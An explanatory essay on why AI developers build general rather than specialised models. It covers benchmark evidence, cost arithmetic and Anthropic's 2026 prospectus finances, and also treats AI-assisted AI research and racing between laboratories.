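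Comparisons across many models tend to favour the general ones, but they are weaker evidence. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested reasoning about real experiments, and 24 general models averaged 37.3% while four science models averaged 25.0%. The researchers note that the two groups also differed in size and training. Size alone can make a large difference. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) gave 300 astronomy questions to general models, whose scores ranged from 0.10 for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters to 0.67 for GPT-5.5. A small model could therefore gain a great deal from specialising in astronomy and still score below GPT-5.5.

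### The "no free lunch" argument

Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors expect specialised models to win for reasons of principle, the first of which is the "No Free Lunch" theorem. A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a program sees three of four on/off switches and has to guess the fourth. The switches have 16 possible arrangements, and for any setting of the first three, the fourth is on in one arrangement and off in another. Every guessing rule is therefore right in exactly eight of the 16, whether it guesses that the fourth switch matches the majority of the other three or the opposite.

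Now suppose the switches are wired together, so that they are always either all on or all off. The majority rule is then always right and the opposite rule always wrong. As Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from the theorem, a method can beat others only if its assumptions fit the problems it is used on.

But the theorem doesn't require those assumptions to be narrow, and one assumption may fit many fields. For example, earlier parts of a sequence help to predict later ones in French, computer programs and proofs, and the transformer uses this in all of them.

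Their second argument, that each extra task takes parameters and compute from the others, is harder to dismiss. As the number of tasks grows without limit, each task's share shrinks towards zero.

This is a good argument for someone who needs a model for only one task. But a company with ten tasks and a fixed budget can train either ten specialists on a tenth of the compute each, or one model on all of it. The single model gains from sharing only if the tasks have something in common. If they all require reading English, following an argument and doing arithmetic, it can learn those skills once, with ten times the compute each specialist would get. Goldfeder and colleagues don't deny this, so the disagreement is about how much real tasks share.

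They also argue that the success of mixture-of-experts models supports their view, because such a model sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. The argument has some merit, although the experts in current models are only partly specialised by subject. It also makes their position hard to test. They predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization". If a general model did match the specialist, they could reply that it must have specialised internally.

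Their proposal has a lot in common with what the large companies already do. They want AI that can learn new tasks quickly, and they recommend starting with self-supervised learning, in which a system learns general knowledge from unlabelled data. Next-token prediction is one form of this. They also agree with Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" that methods which use more computation tend to beat hand-built knowledge, adding only that a system for proteins should still concentrate on proteins. Unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, they think the finished product should be a collection of specialists rather than one model. They also doubt that predicting tokens is the best way to learn.

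### Interference between tasks

If tasks compete for capacity inside a network, the effect should be worst in small networks, and several results fit this. Instruction tuning made Google's smaller FLAN models worse at unfamiliar tasks but made the larger ones better. Gato, a small network trained on hundreds of tasks, did worse at Atari games than a network of the same size trained only on Atari.

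Specialising should therefore help small models most, and it did in the medical experiments, where further pretraining helped the models with 7 billion parameters but not the one with 24 billion. Ficek and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. Contest training raised the small Nemotron's score on the 2025 olympiad by 27 percentage points and the large one's by 5 to 14. The small model had received more of that training, which probably explains part of the difference. But a large general model has probably also learned much of the field already, so it has less to gain.

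Size doesn't completely remove interference. Even the full-sized GPT-3 got worse at translating French when it was tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek trained separate specialists before merging them into DeepSeek-V4, which suggests that its engineers saw a similar risk.

Breadth can also worsen a model's performance in use, even when its parameters stay the same. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first as agents set up for one domain and then as general agents. Most did 10–30% worse on average as general agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 60% of its score on reasoning tasks. Frontier models have improved a lot since then, so the size of the drop may have changed. But a company that needs an agent for one job can avoid the problem cheaply by setting up a general model for that job alone.

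### Where training on one field wins

For language, programming and mathematics, the evidence favours broad pretraining, followed by specialised training or software where the extra accuracy is worth the cost. This evidence is partly indirect, because few experiments compare a broad and a narrow model of the same size and compute. The strongest models in these fields are all broad, and even teams building specialists, such as NVIDIA's, start from a general model. Specialising helps most when the model must be small, or when a program can check the answers and select the good ones.

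There is much less evidence that language models do best when trained only on text from one field, but some small models do. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) compared how well two models sorted reports of terrorist attacks into nine types. ConfliBERT was pretrained on text about armed conflict. ModernBERT, a general model with 149 million parameters, was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens of all kinds, and Meher fine-tuned it on about 170,000 labelled attacks from before 2017. On attacks from 2017 onwards, ConfliBERT was right 79.34% of the time and ModernBERT 75.46%.

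Meher found the two models nearly equal on common types such as bombings and kidnappings, and attributed the gap almost entirely to three rare types, including hijackings. That can't fully explain the gap, because the rare types made up only 1.7% of the labels, and missing every one would lower the score by less than two points, about half the gap. ModernBERT may also have mislabelled other attacks as rare types, since Meher's training method gave a hijacking about 136 times the weight of a bombing. Either way, a researcher who needs to count hijackings has a reason to prefer the specialised model, but the two perform too similarly on bombings to justify the extra effort.

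AlphaFold is much stronger evidence for specialised models. Its designers chose both its architecture and its training for one problem, and it set a new standard of accuracy in predicting protein shapes. This is probably because it learned from protein sequences and from structures that scientists had measured atom by atom. General text teaches a model skills that are useful in both law and programming, but even the many web pages about proteins contain very little that would help it work out where each atom goes.

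The same probably holds for weather forecasting, where the data are decades of measurements of temperature, pressure and wind. This result appeared on a small scale in Gato's tests, where a network with no earlier training did best at the Atari boxing game.

Specialised models are therefore most likely to beat general ones when a field has plenty of its own data, those data have little in common with text or code, and someone can measure the right answer. Such fields are valuable but fairly rare in office work, which is mostly reading, writing, calculating and using software. A general model can also be useful to a biologist without beating AlphaFold, because as an agent it can run AlphaFold on a new sequence, plot the predicted shape and draft the paragraph for the grant application.

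## The commercial case for one model that does many jobs

Few kinds of office work have a specialized AI system as good as AlphaFold, so a company usually gives up little quality by using a general model for office work. A smaller system built for one job might still save the company money, depending mainly on how often the company will use it and who pays to train the general model.

### Sharing one training bill

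Suppose that *n* jobs each need *Q* queries, where a query is one request to a model. A general model costs *F* to train and *g* per query to run. A narrow system costs *B* to build, once for each job, and *s* per query to run. If quality is equal, the general model is the cheaper way to do all the jobs when

*F*/*n* + *gQ* < *B* + *sQ*

Each side is the cost of one job. The developer pays *F* only once, so every new job lowers the share of *F* that the others have to cover. Narrow systems save little this way, because the hundredth costs about as much to build as the first.

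In an example with invented figures, training a general model costs $1 billion, building a narrow system for one job costs $5 million, and all of the systems cost the same to run. The general model is cheaper if it does more than 200 jobs. If it did only three, training it would cost about 67 times as much as building three narrow systems.

A customer has a simpler calculation to make, because the developer has already trained the general model. The customer pays a price *p* per query, and saves money by building its own system only if

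*B* < (*p* − *s*)*Q*

Suppose a customer pays 1 cent per query for a general model, while a specialised model would cost $5 million to build and 0.1 cents per query to run. The specialised model would save $0.009 per query, so the customer would recover the $5 million after $5,000,000/$0.009 ≈ 556 million queries. That would take about 18 months for a bank with a million queries a day, but about 152 years for a firm with 10,000 a day.

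Real decisions also depend on quality and upkeep. A specialised model that prevents expensive mistakes may pay for itself much sooner, but its owner has to pay people to maintain it.

### Anthropic's costs and revenue

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, is the best public evidence on the finances of a frontier developer. The share sale and a private placement raised more than $107 billion and valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

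Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the prospectus to divide Anthropic's computing costs by purpose. The figures for free access and for training are its own estimates. The last row comes from The Indian Express (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
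| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Computing costs as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. After that cost, the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents. Marketing and fees to the companies that resell Claude reduced this to 66 cents.

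About two thirds of the computing bill went on training, research and internal use. That includes the plan to have AI improve AI, which the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the core of the business. This spending is the fixed cost in the inequality. It rose about fivefold in a year, but it is fixed in the sense that it doesn't depend on how many people use the finished model. At $5 million each, the same money would have built nearly 1,200 narrow systems in six months.

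The 85-cent figure can also be used to estimate how many queries a developer has to sell. If Anthropic charged 1 cent per query and kept that share, each query would contribute 0.85 cents towards fixed costs. Covering $1 billion of training would then take about 118 billion queries, the number that 212 of the imaginary banks would make in 18 months.

A shortage of computing capacity may have made these results look better. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its capacity. Tom's Hardware therefore cautions that limited supply, as well as greater efficiency, may have held serving costs down.

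Anthropic's July to September quarter was less impressive, because computing costs rose from 48% of revenue to nearly 60%. In April to June, the company spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). In the next quarter, revenue rose to $17 billion, but computing costs rose to about $10 billion (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, 2026).

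An operating profit of $974 million, the company's first, became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic put this down mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented on short contracts, which cost much more than capacity booked years ahead, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. (The far larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 came mostly from an accounting rule. As the company's value rose, so did the value of notes that investors could exchange for its shares, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.)

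### How breadth brings in customers

A developer can put a general model on sale and then find out what people do with it, while the maker of a narrow system has to choose its customers before building it. Customers mostly used InstructGPT for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so a company that had built one system for each standard academic dataset would have missed the largest market.

Breadth also makes selling easier. Once a bank has checked Claude's security and signed a contract for its programmers, its accountants can start using the same product. Anthropic's existing customers have bought more. For every $100 they spent a year earlier, they were spending about $900 by September 2026, even after accounting for those who had cut back or left. By then, more than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950. Customers of this size provided 74% of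 revenue in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026).

This growth could have come from programmers using Claude nine times as much, rather than from customers using it for more kinds of work. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has driven much of the demand. A better sign of wider use is that more than half of these large customers now use both the platform for building software on Claude and at least one of Anthropic's own applications. About 30% did in late 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This is still weak evidence, since a team of programmers could use both.

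Improving a general model improves every product based on it. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers evidently move to new models quickly, and Anthropic doesn't have to retrain separate systems for law, finance and programming to keep them. But it has only a few months to earn most of a model's revenue before a successor replaces it. The imaginary bank has a worse problem, because the general model may go through three generations in the 18 months the bank needs to recover its $5 million.

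Anthropic defines its potential market broadly. It estimates that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, about a third of the world economy. According to The Tribune (2026), its target industries include finance, healthcare and manufacturing, and it intends to explore robotics. It also told investors that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reported.

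The $40 trillion is the value of the work, and employers would pay far less than that for software to help with it. If competition forces developers to cut prices, their customers will get much of any saving. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue was about $68 billion a year, or 0.17% of the $40 trillion. Still, only a general model could plausibly serve such a large market, and even 1% of it would be $400 billion a year.

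OpenAI has published much less about its finances. It told investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to an unnamed source quoted by Reuters and cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It linked the recent acceleration to the release of GPT-6 Astra, which fits the pattern at Anthropic, where new models bring in revenue across many uses.

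Google can spread the cost of its Gemini models over products it already owns, including its search engine and office software, so it depends less on selling access to the models. It also earns money from a competitor's success, because Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud.

### Paying for capacity years ahead

Data centres take years to build, so Anthropic has to book much of its computing power before it knows how much its customers will use. The October prospectus left the total for these commitments blank, and journalists who added up the contracts got very different answers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) separated cloud contracts from chip leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) explained that Reuters had worked from an earlier, confidential draft. Anthropic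 gave its own total a week later and raised it slightly in a later version, according to *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (Mint, 2026).

| Whose count | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, September 2026 | At least $518 billion | A draft prospectus; Anthropic would owe about 80% regardless of use |
| Forlini, October | $542–567 billion | Computing deals, with an estimate for capacity starting in 2028–2031 |
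| Kahn, October | $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts alone, or with leases of chips |
| The New York Times, October | Up to $807 billion | Also counts deals whose final cost depends on conditions |
| Anthropic, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases, nearly all for computing |
| Anthropic, later version | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

Anthropic's own totals are the most complete, but they leave out $150–175 billion in possible payments under deals without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

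Anthropic must pay about $70 billion within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can pay because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale.

The later years are harder. About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. To bring computing costs back to 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need to take in nearly $200 billion a year, about three times its third-quarter pace. Understanding AI (2026) similarly concluded that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

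Customers have promised far less. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", and it has started offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

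Commitments like these push a developer to keep finding more uses for its model. If Anthropic owes rent on a chip whether or not anyone uses it, running the chip for an extra hour costs almost nothing, so selling that hour to anyone is better than leaving the chip idle. A general model makes buyers much easier to find. If demand from programmers levels off, the same chips and model can serve accountants or hospitals, whereas a company that had booked chips for a protein model would need to find more biologists. Anthropic manages its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

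In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic still had too little capacity, so it rented some at short notice. The pressure will come as the booked capacity arrives, especially if demand slows. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second, and Understanding AI asked whether demand for Claude Code and the other products was close to saturation. One quarter is too little evidence to tell. Anthropic also has some flexibility if demand does slow. Its deals with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, let either side cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, and it can use spare chips for research.

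### Falling prices

AI developers also have to find new uses for their models because the old ones bring in less and less money. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop.

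If the price of a query falls by a factor of 13 each year, a developer whose customers keep asking the same questions would need 13 times as many queries each year to earn the same revenue. Otherwise it has to sell harder work, such as long programming jobs, or reach people who could not afford the model before. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models and said usage rose as a result.

Anthropic is under the same pressure. It said in September that Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because of a lower price and partly because of greater efficiency. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is under 4% of third-quarter revenue, so higher usage has easily made up for it so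 far.

Cheaper general models make it harder to justify building a narrow one. Suppose the price the bank pays for the general model and the running cost of its specialised model both fall 13-fold. The saving per query drops from 0.9 cents to 0.07 cents, and a $5 million specialised model pays for itself only after 7.2 billion queries. If only the general model gets cheaper, it costs less per query than the specialised one, and the bank never recovers its money. A company that plans to specialise therefore has to consider what general models will cost by the time its own is ready.

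### Customers who train their own models

Building costs can fall too, and by much more than 13-fold if someone else has paid for pretraining. Moonshot AI paid to train Kimi K3 and then let others download its parameters. If the bank could adapt an open-weight model for $200,000 and still save 0.9 cents a query, it would break even after 22 million queries, or about three weeks. These figures are again invented, but they illustrate why open weights threaten Anthropic's revenue much more than systems built from scratch do.

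Large bills give customers a reason to try cheaper models. An AI consultant said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Anthropic warned investors that customers might switch, including to open-source models, if they decide that the extra capability of advanced systems isn't worth the price.

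Some developers may be using Claude to build competing models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, as NVIDIA did with GLM-5.2 for its programming contest entry. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers it later found had broken its rules or commercial terms. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI laboratories training on Claude's answers. Stopping them would protect Anthropic's later sales but cost it revenue now.

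Small models can take over routine work without special training. If a company sends 80% of its queries to a model that costs a tenth as much, its bill falls by 72%. Specialising the small model can improve it further, as it did in medicine. Much of this spending may still go to the same developers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell both small and large models.

A bank that adapts Kimi K3 is still using a general model, not returning to the separate systems of the AlphaGo era. General pretraining keeps its economic advantage, but the company that paid for it may not receive the money. If enough customers leave in this way, fewer developers will be willing to release the parameters of expensive models, or to train them at all.

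### Market concentration

The arithmetic that favours one model for many jobs also favours large developers over small ones. In the illustrative example, a developer that sells 118 billion queries has to recover 0.85 cents of training cost on each. A rival that has an equally expensive model but sells a tenth as many queries has to recover 8.5 cents. The larger developer can charge less than its rival and still have money left for the next training run.

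Competition authorities have worried about this for several years, and even more about the companies that supply computing power. In July 2024, the authorities of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union warned in a joint statement that a few firms could control essential inputs such as specialised chips, and that large technology companies could use partnerships to steer the market in their favour. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. They were concerned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and could give the cloud company sensitive information about the developer's business.

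Anthropic's prospectus bears out some of these concerns. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with the company. All three have also invested in Anthropic and use its models. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first, or learn things about its business that would help them compete. It is now arranging dedicated data centres, partly to depend on them less.

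Regulators have so far done little to undo these arrangements. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's partnership with Anthropic qualified for investigation under its merger rules. The Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October 2026, but the demand concerned consumer protection, privacy and safety.

The market for models doesn't yet look like a monopoly. Prices are falling quickly, OpenAI and Anthropic keep overtaking each other, and anyone with enough chips can run a strong Chinese model. There is more reason to worry about chips and data centres. A new developer may be able to start from someone else's open weights, but it still has to rent computing power, often from a company that sells a competing model.

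## Research goals and rivalry between laboratories

DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build general intelligence years before either had a model to sell. Spreading the cost of training across many uses explains why a general model can be profitable, but not why these laboratories wanted one when nobody knew whether it would work.

### Aims before products

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg later recalled that their stated aim in the business plan was to build the world's first artificial general intelligence. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes an early result, a program that learned to play seven video games from the pixels on the screen. The researchers used the same network design and learning method for every game. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a few weeks after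 the paper came out.

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they wanted to advance "digital intelligence" for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The organization's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI didn't sell access to a language model until June 2020.

Both laboratories pursued these aims through several narrow projects rather than a single model, hoping to find general methods. DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game, and later built AlphaGo and AlphaFold. OpenAI worked on language, a robot hand and a program that played the video game Dota 2. When GPT-2 and GPT-3 turned out to do many tasks with one network, OpenAI already had a reason to spend heavily on a larger one, even though GPT-2 was not yet good enough to sell.

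### How the need for compute changed OpenAI

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its original purpose. Emails that the two sides disclosed show that Sam Altman, another founder, told Musk in May 2015 that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He therefore thought it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first.

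OpenAI began as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in its first few years. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, largely for compute. According to the company's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

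Musk and the other founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company, but not on who would control it. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever objected that Musk could gain absolute power over AGI under his terms, even though OpenAI existed partly to keep Hassabis from having such power. Musk left the board in 2018, and that December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

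Each side in a lawsuit publishes the emails that help its case, so this record is incomplete. But Musk and OpenAI agree that donations could not have paid for the compute. The research goal came first, and the cost of pursuing it turned OpenAI into a business that needed customers.

### What benchmarks, papers and hiring reward

Laboratories compare their models on tests that cover many fields. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026, the model led an index from Vals AI with 68.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The index averages results in finance, coding, law and tax, weighted by each sector's share of the US economy, so a model that could only do tax work, even perfectly, would score no more than tax's weight in the index.

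A chart from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has had even more influence. It plots how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that models can complete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other on it, and how companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to keep the line rising. The tasks are mostly software, so a model's position on the chart depends more on its capacity for long, independent work than on its breadth across professions.

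Publication used to give laboratories another reason to build general models. A method that works on many tasks interests researchers in many fields, and Brown and colleagues could report dozens of results for GPT-3 from one training run. This incentive has weakened as the leading companies have become more secretive. Specialised systems can also bring scientific prestige, as when Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

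Ambition also helps a laboratory hire people who could earn a lot anywhere. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make its staff large counteroffers, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Some recruits cared more about the problem than about pay. Dario Amodei led work on GPT-3 before leaving to co-found Anthropic. He grew up in San Francisco during the dot-com boom but had no interest in "writing some website", he told Big Technology for its profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

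Scarce staff and chips are also a reason to build one model rather than several. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Their joint project was Gemini, which Jeff Dean presents as a unified model in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*.

### AI that does AI research

Several laboratories now consider AI research the most valuable job a model could do. A model that speeds up research helps a laboratory build the next model sooner, and that model may speed up research further. This process is called **recursive self-improvement**. In its full form, an AI system designs and trains its successor without human help.

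Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, calls that last stage "closing the loop". In Zvi's reading of the company's prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach that stage. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" for the industry's spending.

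The job requires a fairly broad model, because people who build frontier models write code, keep thousands of chips running, choose experiments and interpret the results. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. A person would normally have needed two or three days.

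But most of these skills are technical, and a model could do all of this without knowing tax law or French poetry. The goal of automating AI research therefore explains why companies combine programming, mathematics and agent work in one model, but not why the same model gives medical advice. Better explanations for that are the broad knowledge that pretraining provides with little extra effort and the companies' wish for more customers.

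Anthropic's tests suggest that its models are much better at running experiments than at choosing them. Its engineers regularly ask a new model to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

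To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

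### Whether research is speeding up

Two reports from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR published one on 5 November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Zvi quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Google published the other, its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in October. A news report on the Russian site ixbt.com, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the Google report's main figures.

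| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the assessment | METR | Google, drawing on a survey of 12 senior staff |
| Share of code written by AI | More than 80% | More than 75% |
| Pace of progress on the company's own index | 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025 | 1.3 times the earlier pace since April 2026, not statistically significant |
| Explanation | Mostly AI's help with research | More investment and compute, for the newest model's high score |
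| Conclusion | Progress about twice as fast | No significant speed-up of research as a whole |

These results conflict less than they appear to. A 30% rise over about half a year is hard to distinguish from chance, so Google's figures can't rule out a modest speed-up. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The companies may also differ. At Google, people still had to contribute to about 88% of code changes in September, and Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.

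Google's leaders have been more enthusiastic than the company was in its report. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create the next version. In *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Mathur (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities. He also called staying at the frontier "priority zero".

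METR's finding is more credible because METR is independent and its team had not expected a substantial speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details risked giving competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

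Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR measured. Those using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may be overestimating, but both figures could be right if AI helps with only part of the work. If 55% of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5 of the original time, which doubles the pace. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the pace would rise only to 2.2 times the original. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic already faces it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

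Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. In OpenAI's own work, the length of the tasks its models finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied. METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks.

Much then depends on whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation requires the same amount of research, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 24 months. If each generation instead requires twice as much research as the last, every one takes 12 months.

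Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, recounts Luis Garicano and Alex Imas's estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR found no strong diminishing returns and expected no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

A company may want this kind of AI even if it doesn't expect an explosion. If two laboratories start at the same point and one becomes 30% faster, it will be nearly four months ahead after a year. That is a useful lead in a market where models earn most of their revenue within six months.

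### Why laboratories race

A laboratory that fears the effects of fast progress may still speed up because its rivals will. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one laboratory, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The rival has the same preferences.

| This laboratory | Its rival | If it mainly wants to lead | If it mainly fears a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 3 | 4 |
| Slows down | Races | 1 | 1 |
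| Races | Slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

Each laboratory ranks the possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A laboratory that mainly wants to lead does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Two such laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get 2 although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. A laboratory that mainly fears a race gives its highest rank to slowing down together, so it will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same. If we treat the ranks as payoffs and write *q* for the chance that the rival slows down, slowing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so slowing is better when *q* is above one half.

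Trust is much harder with more rivals. With five rivals, the slowdown would fail if even one kept racing. If each is independently 80% likely to keep its word, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. For that chance to reach 50%, the laboratory would need to be about 87% sure of each rival.

Anthropic says it is the laboratory that fears a race. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argues that pausing alone would mostly change who is in front. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Clark's forecast for 2028 is close to that condition, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still compete. Such statements are weak evidence of what a company wants, because a company that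 mainly wanted to lead would also want its rivals to believe it would stop if they did.

### The attempts to slow down in 2026

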